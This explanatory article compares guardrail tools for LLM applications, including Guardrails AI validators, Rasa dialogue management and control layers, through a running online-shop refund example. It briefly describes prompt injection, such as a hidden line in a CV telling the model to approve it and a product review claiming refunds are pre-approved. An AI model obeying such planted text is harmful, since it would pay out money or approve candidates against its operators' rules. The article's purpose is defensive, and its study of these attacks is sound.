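# Guardrail Tools for LLM Applications: Guardrails AI, Semantic Routers, LangChain and LangGraph, and Rasa Compared

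## What a guardrail can check in an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM application is the software around such a model: the chat window, the databases, the connections to payment and email systems, and the code that passes text between them. A guardrail is any check or constraint on the application's inputs, outputs or actions that is not part of the model's training. For example, it may search a reply for card numbers or hold a payment until an employee approves it.

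The need for guardrails grew as these applications began to take actions as well as answer questions. A shop can apologise for a wrong answer, but an assistant with access to the payment system can send money to the wrong person. Such assistants are called agents, meaning applications in which the model chooses which functions to run, and they are now standard products. At the start of December 2026, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Amazon's cloud business had added refund processing to its customer-service software.

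### A refund request and four rules

Consider an online shop with an assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop has four rules:

1. Only the verified account holder gets a refund.
2. A refund above $200 needs a person's approval.
3. The assistant never repeats a card number.
4. The assistant gives no legal advice.

A customer writes that a blender arrived broken, asks for $340 back on card 4111 1111 1111 1111, and asks whether to sue.

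This message involves all four rules, which have so little in common that a check that works well for one may be useless for another. The first rule depends on a fact about the customer that isn't in the message. The second concerns a number attached to an action, the third a string of digits, and the fourth the meaning of the assistant's answer.

### The path of a message

The program receives the customer's message as user input before any model does. At that point, the program can refuse the message, alter it or send it elsewhere.

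Many applications then fetch text that may help with the answer, such as the shop's returns policy, the order record or a few reviews of the blender. Developers call this step retrieval. The program combines the retrieved text with the customer's message, the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then sends the combined text, called the prompt, to the model.

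The model returns text, which may be a reply to the customer. If the developer has supplied a list of functions, or tools, the model may instead return a tool call, which is a request that the program run one of them with specific arguments. For the blender, the call might be `issue_refund(order="58213", amount=340)`. No money moves unless the program runs the function. Ordinary code can check the order number and the amount before that happens, so this is the natural place for a guardrail on actions.

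The tool returns a result, such as a confirmation or an error. The program adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, can repeat many times before the customer reads anything. One pass might find the order, another check the delivery date, and another issue the refund. Eventually the model produces a reply, and the program sends it.

The model retains nothing between calls. It appears to remember because the program stores the conversation so far, along with facts such as whether the customer has logged in, and copies the relevant parts into the next prompt. This stored information is the conversation state. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, works on the same principle. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts with a fresh context, and the program loads written instructions and notes into it.

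A developer can put a check at any of these steps. An enforcement point is a place in the program where a check runs and its result can change what happens next. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a 2026 scheme for such checks, has eight enforcement points, from the start of a session to its end. A log that records a bad refund after the payment has gone out is not an enforcement point, because it can't stop the payment. Inputs other than the customer's message also need checking. Bhavsar points out in *What Is a Guardrail in AI?*, an article for the software company Splunk, that a poisoned database or outside document can feed instructions to the model just as a user can.

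### Why a rule in the prompt is only a request

Writing the shop's four rules into the system prompt takes five minutes and mostly works, but nothing in the program enforces them.

The model receives the shop's rules and the customer's message as a single text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that a model has no inherent division between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms, and programmers fixed it with queries that keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that LLMs will ever have an equivalent fix. He gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. In the shop, a product review might contain the sentence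 "all refunds on this item are pre-approved", and retrieval would copy it into the prompt alongside the real rules.

An agent can also break policy without an attacker. *PolicyGuard* (2026) covers cases in which the customer and the customer-service agent are both honest, but the agent skips a step, such as verifying identity before a refund. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied the consequences of such mistakes in a simulated airline whose tools run any well-formed call. The company's policy exists only as a document for the model to follow, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error message. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported a problem.

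Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the effect of policy enforcement on an agent in a simulated shop. The agent ran on a 26-billion-parameter model and had the policy in its prompt. Of the 611 tool calls that changed a record, 188 (30.8%) broke one of the policy clauses the researchers scored. With a fixed check between the model and the tools, which makes no model call, 40 of 582 (6.9%) did. On a more lenient reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm, the improvement falls from 4.5-fold to 2.6-fold, which is still large.

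That model is small, and stronger models do better. In the airline test, gpt-5.2 completed 61.2% of runs correctly, about twice the rate of gpt-4o-mini. But when Reddy and colleagues added their checks to gpt-5.2, they still blocked something in 43 of 250 runs. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a GPT 5.4 agent on airline, retail and telecom requests, repeating each task four times. On average, the agent succeeded all four times on 42% of tasks, and on 62% when a second LLM component compared its progress with a chart of the policy's steps. These scores count every kind of failure, not just broken rules, and newer models have appeared since. Still, they suggest that an agent may get the same case right on one attempt and wrong on another, and that a shop with thousands of refunds will see both outcomes.

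Anthropic warns in *Steering Claude Code* (2026) that its own model, Claude, usually follows a written prohibition but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or under an injected instruction. It concludes that "a real guardrail needs to be deterministic". OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, similarly advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to use the system prompt as a security control and to check permissions outside the model.

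The rules are still worth including in the prompt when a guardrail also checks them. Blocking a refund protects the shop but leaves the customer with a broken blender, and Reddy and colleagues concede that an agent may fail to recover after a block. An agent with the rules in its prompt is more likely to ask for identification before it attempts the refund.

### Four kinds of tool, and the control layer

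A validator is a function that tests text or data against one criterion and returns pass or fail. Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library, provides validators and the code to run them on the model's inputs and outputs. In the shop, a validator could search every reply for card numbers.

A semantic router acts earlier. It compares the meaning of a message with example sentences to choose a route. Given examples such as "can I take you to court?", a router could match the customer's question about suing to a fixed answer that recommends a lawyer, so no model would write the answer.

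An orchestration framework is a library that connects model calls, tools and stored state into a program. LangChain and LangGraph, both made by the same company, are orchestration frameworks. A developer can use them to lay out the refund as a series of steps, with the approval before the payment. The program can also run validators and routers as steps, so the categories overlap in practice.

Rasa is a dialogue manager, which decides what an assistant does next based on the conversation so far. Its current version follows a flow, a written sequence of steps for one task, and stores facts in named variables called slots. A refund flow might ask for the order number, store it in a slot, verify the customer, and then compare the amount with the limit.

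All four tools usually keep their rules inside the application. A company with ten assistants on three frameworks may therefore write its $200 limit many times, with no guarantee that the copies match. Microsoft complains in its announcement of the Agent Control Specification that security rules are scattered across prompts, application code and framework settings. A control layer is a separate component that holds the rules in one place. The application describes what it is about to take in, do or send, and the layer returns a verdict. The layer does not choose tools or run the conversation, and it works only if the application requests a verdict and acts on it.

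### Checks, verdicts and mistakes

A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, such as whether the amount is above 200, and gives the same result for the same input. LangChain's card detector uses the Luhn test, which works because the last digit of a genuine card number is a checksum. The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total must end in 0, and for the customer's number it is 30.

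Legal advice can't be detected by an exact test such as a checksum. A keyword search for "legal" would miss "You would probably win in small claims court", which breaks the shop's rule, and flag "our legal department is closed today", which doesn't. Developers therefore use a model-based check, in which a trained classifier or an LLM judges the text and is sometimes wrong. LangChain also separates its model-based guardrails from its rule-based ones. A model-based check often produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for failure. For scores from 0 to 1, Bhavsar suggests blocking text below 0.15, passing text above 0.85, and sending everything between to a human reviewer.

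A check returns a verdict, which is usually to allow what it checked, change it, deny it or send it to a person. The blender case could need all four. The program may allow the order lookup, mask the digits in the reply, deny a draft that predicts the outcome of a lawsuit, and send the $340 refund to an employee.

A guardrail can produce a false positive, which blocks something legitimate, or a false negative, which lets a violation through. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's assistant drafts 10,000 replies a day, of which 100 contain legal advice. A classifier catches 95% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It blocks 95 violations and misses 5, but it also blocks 198 harmless replies, which are about two-thirds of everything it blocks. Reducing false positives usually means missing more violations, and the right balance depends on how much harm each kind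 of mistake does.

Fixed rules also make mistakes, and they repeat the same ones every time. About one in ten random 16-digit strings passes the Luhn test, so a rule may mistake a long order number for a card number, and it may miss a real card number that a customer spells out as "four one one one". Yu and colleagues used an LLM to turn written policy into fixed rules, and found that the clause "authenticate the user before any action" had become a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no customer could be authenticated. In an audit by Reddy and colleagues, one check was right in all 161 of its blocks, but another was right in only 5% of its blocks. Some of the 43 runs in which the checks stopped gpt-5.2 may therefore not have been violations.

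A check may crash or take too long. The program can then block the action, which is called failing closed, or let it through, which is called failing open. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in their checks would not block honest work. Microsoft chose to fail closed in its specification, where an error counts as a denial. Bhavsar would fail closed where safety depends on the check, and perhaps fail open for tone or formatting. This seems right for the shop, because a customer can wait an hour for $340 and a slightly curt reply harms nobody.

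### Six questions to ask of any tool

1. What does it see? A check that receives only the reply cannot know whether the customer has logged in. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe actions that look proper in every respect and still break company policy, because the deciding fact is not in view.
2. What does it decide? It may judge a sentence, choose a route, order the steps of a task or rule on a payment.
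3. Is the decision a fixed rule or a statistical judgement? Some tools mix the two, for instance when a model extracts the amount from the message and a fixed rule then compares it with $200.
4. Can it stop an action before it takes effect? A perfect check on the final reply is too late for a refund that went out two steps earlier.
5. What does it remember across turns? Two refunds of $170 each pass a $200 limit. To catch the pair, a check needs a record of the first when it rules on the second, whether it keeps that record itself or receives it from the program.
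6. What happens when it fails? This covers crashes and timeouts, and also the wrong verdicts that nobody notices.

### When the tools appeared

- 2016: Rasa, as an open-source toolkit for chatbots, several years before LLM assistants.
- 2022: LangChain.
- 2023: Guardrails AI.
- 2023: NeMo Guardrails, the chip company Nvidia's toolkit for steering conversations.
- 2023: Semantic Router, an open-source library from the company Aurelio AI.
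- 2023: Rasa's first version that combines an LLM with written flows.
- 2024: LangGraph.
- 2025: LangChain's middleware, code that runs at set moments around model calls and tool calls.
- June 2026: Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, in public preview.
- December 2026: AWS Greenlight, a preview service that, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent*, keeps agents inside limits a company defines.

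## Rasa before large language models, 2016 to 2022

Rasa Open Source, which dates from 2016, is a dialogue manager. The developer lists in advance everything the assistant can recognise, store, do and say, and trained models only choose from these lists, so no model writes text. Most chatbot platforms of the period worked this way. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Rasa researchers, lists Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS and IBM's Watson as other examples.

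### Intents, entities, slots and actions

An intent is a label for what the customer wants, such as `request_refund` or `ask_legal_advice`. An entity is a detail in the message, such as an amount or an order number. The developer writes example sentences for each intent and marks the entities in them. Rasa then trains a classifier on these examples.

A mapping specifies which entity Rasa stores in which slot. An action is anything the assistant can do next, such as sending a fixed reply, starting to collect details, running some of the developer's own code, or waiting for the customer. The domain file lists all of these by name.

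### One turn, step by step

Suppose a customer writes "I'd like a refund for order 58213".

1. The classifier scores the intents. `request_refund` might get a confidence of 0.94. The classifier also picks out 58213 as an order number.
2. If every intent falls below a threshold, Rasa assigns a special intent, `nlu_fallback`, and a rule can then ask the customer to rephrase. The example in Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* sets the threshold at 0.7.
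3. Rasa adds the message, the intent and any new slot values to the tracker, its record of the conversation.
4. Several components, called policies, each predict the next action and attach a confidence. The action with the highest confidence wins.
5. Rasa runs that action, records it in the tracker and consults the policies again. The turn ends when the winning action is to wait for the next message. By default, Rasa allows at most ten predictions per message.

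Three policies do most of the work.

| Policy | How it chooses an action | Confidence | Priority in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule policy | Finds a written rule that fits | 1 if one fits | 6 |
| Memoisation policy | Finds a training conversation that matches the last few turns | 1 if one matches, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| TED policy | Compares the conversation with every action, using a trained model | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |

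TED (Transformer Embedding Dialogue) turns the conversation so far and each action into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the conversation is to each action. It converts these similarities into confidences that add up to 1. Rasa presented this as a replacement for writing an if/else statement for every possible turn.

Rasa's *Policies* explains that priority matters only when two policies are equally confident. A rule with a confidence of 1 beats a TED prediction with a confidence of 0.97, regardless of priority. If a rule and a memorised conversation both have a confidence of 1, the rule wins because its priority is 6 and the memorised conversation's is 3.

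A second fallback applies when Rasa has recognised the intent but no policy predicts the next action with enough confidence. The assistant apologises, asks the customer to rephrase, and returns the conversation to its state before the message, so that the failed turn doesn't affect later predictions. The default confidence threshold is 0.3 according to *Policies* and 0.4 according to *Fallback and Human Handoff*, so it is safer to set it explicitly.

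### Rules, stories and forms

A rule describes a short exchange that should always go the same way. It can apply anywhere in the conversation or only under a condition, such as a particular slot value. By default, a rule covers a single customer message, though the assistant may take several actions in response. Rasa's *Rules* warns developers not to overuse rules, because they cannot generalise to conversations their author did not foresee.

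Stories are for longer exchanges. A story is an example conversation, written as a sequence of intents and actions and used as training data. The memoisation policy follows a story when the current conversation matches it, and TED generalises from the stories when none match. Rasa's *Writing Conversation Data* recommends letting test users try the assistant early and writing stories from what they do, since nobody can plan for every digression. After training, Rasa also checks rules and stories for contradictions, such as two rules that answer the same intent differently, and reports any it finds.

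Most business tasks need a few facts before anything can happen, and a form collects them. The developer lists the required slots, here the order number and the amount, and writes one rule to start the form and another for when it is complete:

```yaml
rules:
- rule: Start the refund form
  steps:
  - intent: request_refund
  - action: refund_form
  - active_loop: refund_form

- rule: Handle the completed form
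  condition:
  - active_loop: refund_form
  steps:
  - action: refund_form
  - active_loop: null
  - slot_was_set:
    - requested_slot: null
  - action: action_issue_refund
```

The form asks for the first slot that is still empty. After each answer, it can run validation code, which might look up the order number in the shop's database. If the number doesn't exist, the code empties the slot and the form asks again. Customers also reply with questions, such as "why do you need that?". If a reply doesn't fill the slot, the form lets another action run, and a rule can then supply an explanation and restart the form. Rasa's *Forms* strongly recommends building these conversation paths by talking to the assistant and correcting it, because developers who write them by hand tend to miss cases.

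### Custom actions

The last line of the example, `action_issue_refund`, is a custom action, which is code that the shop writes itself. It runs in a separate program called the action server. When a policy selects a custom action, Rasa sends the server an HTTP request with the action's name, the conversation's ID, the tracker and the domain. The server runs the code and returns any replies for the customer and any events to add to the tracker, such as new slot values. A developer can write the server in any language.

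This split matters for guardrails because Rasa determines only when to call `action_issue_refund`. The code on the server controls what the call does, and Rasa's role ends before the server issues the refund.

### The broken blender in Rasa

The customer with the broken blender asks for $340 back and asks whether to sue. This message fits two intents, but the classifier can return only one. GauravSharma asked about this in the Rasa forum thread *Why seperate data for multi-intent?* and was told that the classifier would never find two intents in one message.

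Suppose the intent classifier gives `request_refund` a score of 0.48 and `ask_legal_advice` 0.45. Both are below the 0.7 threshold, so the fallback starts. Rasa can also start the fallback when the gap between the top two scores is smaller than a minimum, called the ambiguity threshold. An example in a Packt textbook sets this minimum at 0.1, so the 0.03 gap here would also trigger the fallback.

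In Rasa's two-stage fallback, the assistant first asks the customer to confirm its best guess, a refund. If the customer says yes, the conversation continues as if the classifier had been sure, and the question about suing is lost. If the customer says no, the assistant asks them to rephrase. If confidence is still low, it asks for confirmation again, and after a second no it can pass the conversation to a person. With scores of 0.81 and 0.12, there would be no fallback. The refund form would start, and nothing in the conversation would show that the customer had asked about anything else.

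The usual remedy for messages with more than one intent was a combined intent. In *Is there a better way to handle multiple intents*, another forum thread, Ankita gives the example `affirm+ask_transport` for messages like "Yes. How do I get there?" and complains that each combination needs its own training sentences. Six intents make 15 possible pairs. The reply was that only a few of these occur in practice, which is probably true, but the developer still has to identify them.

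With a combined intent for refunds and legal questions, the shop's assistant can send its fixed reply about lawyers and then start the form. The amount is already in its slot, so the assistant only has to ask for the order number. The custom action finds that 340 is above 200 and puts the refund in an employee's queue. The assistant then sends a prepared sentence saying that someone will review it.

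### What the closed lists guarantee

The assistant can only take actions that someone has written. Its replies are also written in advance, as long as its custom actions use only prepared text. Rasa lets a custom action send its own replies, so one that copies text from a database can show the customer something the developer has never read.

This suits two of the shop's four rules well. The assistant gives no legal advice unless an employee writes it into a reply. It repeats the card number only if a reply includes the customer's own words or a slot that holds the number. But the number stays in the tracker, which Rasa sends to the action server with every request, so the shop still has to keep the number out of its logs. Injected instructions have little effect because no component follows instructions in text. For example, a review claiming that all refunds are pre-approved doesn't affect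 Rasa's dialogue policies.

The other two rules depend on the shop's code. A slot records what the customer said, and a customer can type somebody else's order number. Rasa calls `action_issue_refund` whether or not the person in the chat owns the account, so the action has to check the login against the shop's records.

The $200 limit belongs in the same place because stories alone can't guarantee that approval comes before payment. The memoisation policy would follow a story that puts approval first, but when a conversation strays from every story, TED may choose the next action, which could be the payment. An action that compares the amount with $200 before paying is safe however the conversation reaches it.

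The lists also don't ensure that Rasa picks the right intent. A low confidence score triggers a fallback, but Rasa treats a wrong intent with a high score as if it were correct.

### Why intent lists became hard to maintain

A team can remember ten intents, but Bocklisch and colleagues describe how people labelling messages lose track of which intent is which when there are several hundred. Stories and rules also rely on particular sequences of intents, so adding or redefining an intent can change the classifier's results and break conversations that used to work.

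The labels also follow the company's tasks, while customers describe their own situation. A bank may have the intents `block_card` and `replace_card`, but a customer writes "I lost my wallet", which could call for either. The classifier also usually sees one message at a time, so it lacks context. If an airline's assistant asks whether someone is travelling in economy and the answer is "sadly", a person understands that this means yes. An experimental policy in Rasa 2.8 could flag an intent that was unlikely at that point in the conversation, but it could not work out what the customer had meant.

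Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with intents and once with a newer Rasa design in which an LLM interprets messages. They tested both on 71 conversations, many of which included corrections, interruptions or changes of subject. The version with 26 intents passed 34 (47.9%), and the LLM version passed 68 (95.8%).

Those numbers come from a company comparing its old product with the one it now sells, and it used the test conversations as a guide while building both versions. More stories would presumably have raised the older version's score. The researchers warn against relying too much on the figures and note that the tests vary what customers do, not how they phrase it. Still, the intent version needed 1,713 lines of code and data, compared with 1,169 for the newer one, so a lack of effort on the old design doesn't explain the gap.

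### The case for a closed list

Kharitonova, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automating the Initial Development of Intent-Based Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* that the older design is more predictable, easier to audit and safer when it makes mistakes than an agent that generates replies freely. A compliance officer at the shop could read every prepared reply in an afternoon. If the system misreads a message, the customer usually gets an irrelevant reply, but one the shop has approved.

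In one of the test assistants that Kharitonova and colleagues built, the classifier read 20% of refusals as agreement. That assistant was a prototype with little training data, and it only gave out bus times, but the same mistake after "Shall I go ahead with the refund?" would be expensive. The closed list works best where the choices are few and the consequences serious, as with the payment itself. Understanding what a customer means is a much more open problem, and a fixed set of labels never suited it very well.

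### Maintenance mode, and LLMs as Rasa developers

Rasa now lists the open-source version as in maintenance mode, and its project page directs developers to the LLM-based successor with the words "We have moved beyond intents." The old code remains available under the Apache licence, so a company with a working assistant can keep running it, but a new project that adopted it would be going against Rasa's own recommendation.

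LLMs might have kept Rasa's old design practical by taking over the tedious work of writing intents, domains and stories. Kharitonova and colleagues gave four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Small 3.2) transcripts of telephone calls and asked each to write all three for a Rasa assistant. Each model worked from two sets of calls, one in English about bus times and one in French about hotel bookings, which made eight projects in all.

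None of the eight assistants worked as delivered. Every project had names that didn't match across files, and five had rules that contradicted their stories. After repairing the files enough for Rasa to train on them, the researchers ran 50 scripted conversations through each assistant. Seven assistants completed none of the conversations, and GPT-4o's bus assistant completed 32%, even though its classifier had a perfect score on its short list of intents.

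The researchers then made 93 small corrections by hand, 42 of which restructured rules and forms. After these corrections, every assistant completed at least 70% of the conversations, and four completed them all. Two developers, each with more than ten years' experience, reviewed the results. They broadly agreed that the intents were generally solid, but that the stories and rules were not what a human Rasa developer would have written.

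The models are much less capable than those of late 2026, which might make fewer of these mistakes. The final scores also overstate how well the assistants performed, because the researchers corrected each assistant until it passed the same scripts they scored it on. When a custom action held up the tests, they replaced it with a fixed reply, so a booking could count as complete without any code checking whether the customer was entitled to make it.

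## Guardrails AI and the validation of model inputs and outputs, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can read an LLM's replies in advance, as a compliance officer could with every reply of an old Rasa assistant, so the program has to check each LLM reply after the model produces it. Guardrails AI is a library for such checks, made by a San Francisco company of the same name. Its code repository dates from January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A year later, TMCnet (2024) reported more than 10,000 downloads a month. In September 2026, Harvey (2026), a legal AI company that had just bought Guardrails AI, reported more than 250,000 monthly downloads.

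### The Guard and its validators

The library's central object is a Guard, which holds one or more validators and runs them on text. A program can pass existing text to `guard.validate(text)`, or it can call the Guard in place of the model, and the Guard then calls the model and checks its output. To check the customer's message before the model receives it, the developer attaches a validator with `on="messages"`.

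Without its import and registration lines, a validator for the shop's rule about card numbers might look like this:

```python
CARD = re.compile(r"\b(?:\d[ -]?){15}\d\b")

class NoCardNumber(Validator):
    def validate(self, value, metadata):
        masked = CARD.sub("[number removed]", value)
        if masked == value:
            return PassResult()
        return FailResult(
            error_message="The text contains a card number.",
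            fix_value=masked,
        )
```

The first line describes 16 digits, with or without spaces or hyphens between them. `value` is the text to check, and `metadata` holds any extra information the program passes in.

Suppose the model drafts "Your $340 will go back to card 4111 1111 1111 1111." The masked text differs from the draft, so the validator returns a `FailResult`. The result contains an error message and a fix value, which is a corrected version of the text, in this case "Your $340 will go back to card [number removed]." The draft "Your refund is on its way" has nothing to mask, so the validator returns a `PassResult`.

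This validator misses card numbers spelled out in words and American Express numbers, which have 15 digits. It also flags any 16-digit parcel number, although adding the Luhn test would remove most of those false positives.

In February 2024, the company opened Guardrails Hub, a catalogue of ready-made validators. Some apply simple rules, and others use trained models. The validators are now on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, which listed 76 packages from the project in July 2026, most of them validators. For example, `valid-range` compares a number with a minimum and a maximum, `detect-pii` looks for personal data such as names and email addresses, and `restrict-to-topic` checks that a text keeps to permitted subjects.

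The catalogue is uneven. One validator passes only texts of exactly two words, and another checks for negative statements about a company called Sky Electric. `responsiveness-check` and `politeness-check` have the same description. A developer should read a validator's code and test it on the application's own messages before relying on it.

A Guard can run several validators on the same text. In an example from Guardrails AI's *guardrails-ai/guardrails*, the project's front page on GitHub, one Guard checks for competitors' names and toxic language. "An apple a day keeps a doctor away" passes both checks. "Shut the hell up! Apple just released a new iPhone" fails both, and the error lists both reasons.

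### Describing structured output

Sometimes a program needs the model to return data in separate fields instead of prose. To look up an order, for example, the shop's code needs the order number and the amount. The developer therefore writes a schema that lists each field, its type and any validators that apply to it.

Guardrails AI first used its own schema language, RAIL (Reliable AI Markup Language), a form of XML. Validators for each field in a RAIL file could be listed in the field's `format` attribute. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* describes a security flaw in versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.10 that let Python code hidden in one of these XML files run on the machine of anyone who loaded it.

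The library still accepts RAIL, but its current examples use Pydantic, a widely used Python library in which a developer describes data as a class. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* gives the example of a fast-food order. The class has one field for the item, which must be in lower case, and another for the quantity, which must be between 1 and 10. The Guard returns three entries, with quantities of 1, 2 and 1, for the order "I want a burger with two large fries and a coke zero".

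The Guard has two ways to get a model to produce output that fits a schema. If the model supports function calling, the Guard presents the schema as a function whose arguments the model must fill in. Otherwise, it adds the schema to the prompt. Neither method checks whether the values are correct. If a customer asks for $34 and the model writes 340, the amount is still a well-formed number.

### One failing reply, seven outcomes

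Each validator has its own `on_fail` setting, which determines what happens when validation fails, so a single Guard can correct a card number and block legal advice. The table shows how each setting handles the draft "Your $340 will go back to card 4111 1111 1111 1111."

| Setting | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| `exception` | An error, which the program has to catch |
| `noop` | The draft, unchanged, with a record that it failed |
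| `fix` | "Your $340 will go back to card [number removed]." |
| `filter` | An empty response; in structured output, everything except the failed field |
| `refrain` | Nothing, even if other fields passed |
| `reask` | A new draft from the model, if one passes |
| `fix_reask` | The masked draft if it passes a second check, otherwise the result of a reask |

The default `on_fail` action is `noop`. If a developer installs a card-number validator and forgets this setting, the validator logs the card numbers but customers still see them. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a text with a name and an email address passes through a Guard set to `noop` and comes out unchanged. The result's `validation_passed` field is `False`, but the check enforces nothing unless the program reads that field and acts on it.

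`fix` works only if the validator supplies a fix value, and not all validators do. Removing a card number is simple, but no preset rule can turn a prediction about a lawsuit into acceptable advice. A developer can also supply a custom function that receives the failed text and the reasons for failure, and can return any value. For legal advice, it could return the shop's prepared sentence about consulting a lawyer.

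`reask` depends on the validator's error message, and the documentation's sample validator gets part of that message wrong. The validator searches for two swear words. According to the documentation, a model that wrote "damn you!" will receive a message that quotes this draft and lists both words. But the code deletes the swear word before composing the message, so the message would list both words but quote the draft as " you!", which contains neither. The search is also case-sensitive, so "Damn you!" passes.

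### Reasking as an algorithm

The developer chooses the maximum number of reasks with a setting called `num_reasks`. The loop then works as follows:

1. Send the messages to the model and get a draft.
2. Run the validators on the draft.
3. If the draft passes, return it and stop.
4. If it fails and no reasks remain, stop with a failed validation, which the program has to handle.
5. Otherwise, write a new prompt that includes the error messages, get another draft, subtract one from the remaining reasks and return to step 2.

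If each draft passes independently with probability 0.8 and the developer allows two reasks, all three attempts fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so 99.2% of requests end with a draft that passes. The program makes a second call to the model in 20% of cases and a third in 4%, for an average of 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 calls per request. In general, with a pass probability of *p* and *k* reasks, the final pass rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*+1).

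Retries help less than they seem to, because the failures are seldom independent. The same model is answering the same customer with the same retrieved text, so whatever caused the first failure is usually still there. If the customer has asked "which card are you sending it to?", every draft is likely to include the card number.

If 80% of requests are easy and pass with probability 0.95 on each attempt, while 20% are hard and pass with probability 0.2, the pass rate on the first attempt is still 80%. After two reasks, 51.2% of the hard requests have failed every time, and the overall pass rate is just under 90%. Out of 10,000 requests, 1,025 fail instead of 80, and the average rises to 1.33 calls per request.

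The error message may partly make up for this, because it gives the model information it lacked on the first attempt. A shop can measure the effect by recording separate pass rates for the first, second and third attempts. If the third attempt rarely passes, it adds delay and cost for little benefit.

Reasking also can't fix errors that the validator misses. The loop begins only after a draft fails validation, so if the validator wrongly passes a draft containing legal advice, the customer receives it. The 99.2% is the share of requests that satisfied the validator, which may be quite different from the share that followed the shop's rule.

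Reasking can even increase the number of misses. If a customer keeps pressing for a prediction about court, and every draft therefore contains legal advice, a validator that misses 5% of such drafts lets a violation through 5% of the time with a single attempt. With two reasks, the probability rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, assuming the misses are independent. It rises because the loop stops at the first draft that passes, and in this case only a draft the validator has misjudged can pass.

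An output can also pass validation without being useful. In one of the documentation's examples, the user asks for a made-up person and email address, and the Guard checks for personal data. After one reask, the output passes the check, but it has the placeholders `<PERSON>` and `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` where the invented details should be.

### Why the project recommends exceptions

Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions over reasks and fixes as applications become more complex. An exception returns control to the program, which can respond according to which validator failed. The shop could mask a card number, replace legal advice with its prepared sentence, and pass the conversation to an employee if both checks fail at once.

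The program has to handle the exception properly. The documentation's examples catch the error and print a message, which is fine for a demonstration. But a real assistant that checks a finished draft with `guard.validate` still has the draft after the error. If the code only logs the error and then sends the reply, the guardrail fails open and the user receives the draft anyway.

The library handles errors from the model's provider separately. If the provider is overloaded or the connection times out, the Guard retries at increasing intervals until the wait between attempts reaches 60 seconds. This suits overnight jobs better than live chat, where the customer may leave before a reply arrives.

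### Streaming, servers and local models

Most chat assistants stream their replies, displaying the text while the model is still generating it. The text arrives in small pieces, so a card number could be split in two, and neither half would look like a card number. The validators therefore accumulate text before checking it, and by default Guardrails AI waits for about a sentence. A sentence is enough to check for personal data, but a politeness check may need more text to recognise sarcasm (Guardrails AI, 2024).

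Of the built-in settings for handling a failed check, only `noop` and `exception` support streaming. A reask would be awkward anyway, since the customer may already have read the first two sentences of the failed draft. An exception can stop the rest of the reply but can't take back what is already on the screen. For a reply about a disputed refund, the shop may prefer to wait for the complete text and check it all at once.

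The library can also run as a separate web service. The developer starts it with `guardrails start`, and other programs send it text over HTTP, so several assistants can share one card-number validator even if some aren't written in Python. A program that uses OpenAI's client software can instead send its requests to the service's address, and the service then calls the model and validates the output. This arrangement has the advantage of failing closed, because the assistant gets no reply from the model when the service is down.

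Validators that use trained models need more hardware than those that search for patterns. By default, the model runs inside the application's process. Guardrails AI warns that such models use a lot of memory and can add long delays without suitable hardware, such as graphics processors. A developer can instead run the model on a separate server and give the validator its address.

### The refund request and two validators

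If a shop has attached `NoCardNumber` to the input with the `fix` setting, the Guard masks the card number in the message about the broken blender before the model receives it, so the model can't repeat the number. Attaching the validator to the output also would catch a number from another source, such as the order record.

The shop also has a topic validator with "legal advice" on its list of forbidden subjects. If it checked the input, it would probably reject the whole message because of the question about suing, and the resulting exception would also block a legitimate refund request. The validator works better on the output, since the shop's rule concerns what the assistant says. If the draft predicts that the customer would win in small claims court, the validator rejects it, and the program sends the sentence about consulting a lawyer instead.

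Suppose the model drafts "I've refunded your $340. I can't advise on legal matters, but a lawyer can." It should pass both validators because it contains no card number or legal advice. But neither validator can check who is logged in, whether the order belongs to that person, or whether an employee approved the payment. If the draft is true, the refund was issued before the validators ran.

### Validating a tool call's arguments

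To check the refund itself, the developer has to write code that passes the tool call's arguments to a Guard before the tool runs. The arguments are structured data, so a Pydantic class can describe them:

```python
class RefundArgs(BaseModel):
    order: str
    amount: float = Field(
        validators=[ValidRange(min=0.01, max=200, on_fail="exception")]
    )

guard = Guard.for_pydantic(output_class=RefundArgs)
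guard.validate('{"order": "58213", "amount": 340}')
```

The last line raises an error because 340 is above 200. The program can catch the error and put the refund in an employee's queue. For a refund of $150, it would continue to `issue_refund`.

The `on_fail` setting matters more here than it did for a reply. If a range validator's fix value is the nearest permitted number, `fix` changes $340 to $200 and the program pays the $200 without approval. With `reask`, the model receives an error saying that $340 is too high and may then propose $200, or two refunds of $170. Only a person can approve the larger refund, so the program should stop and request that approval.

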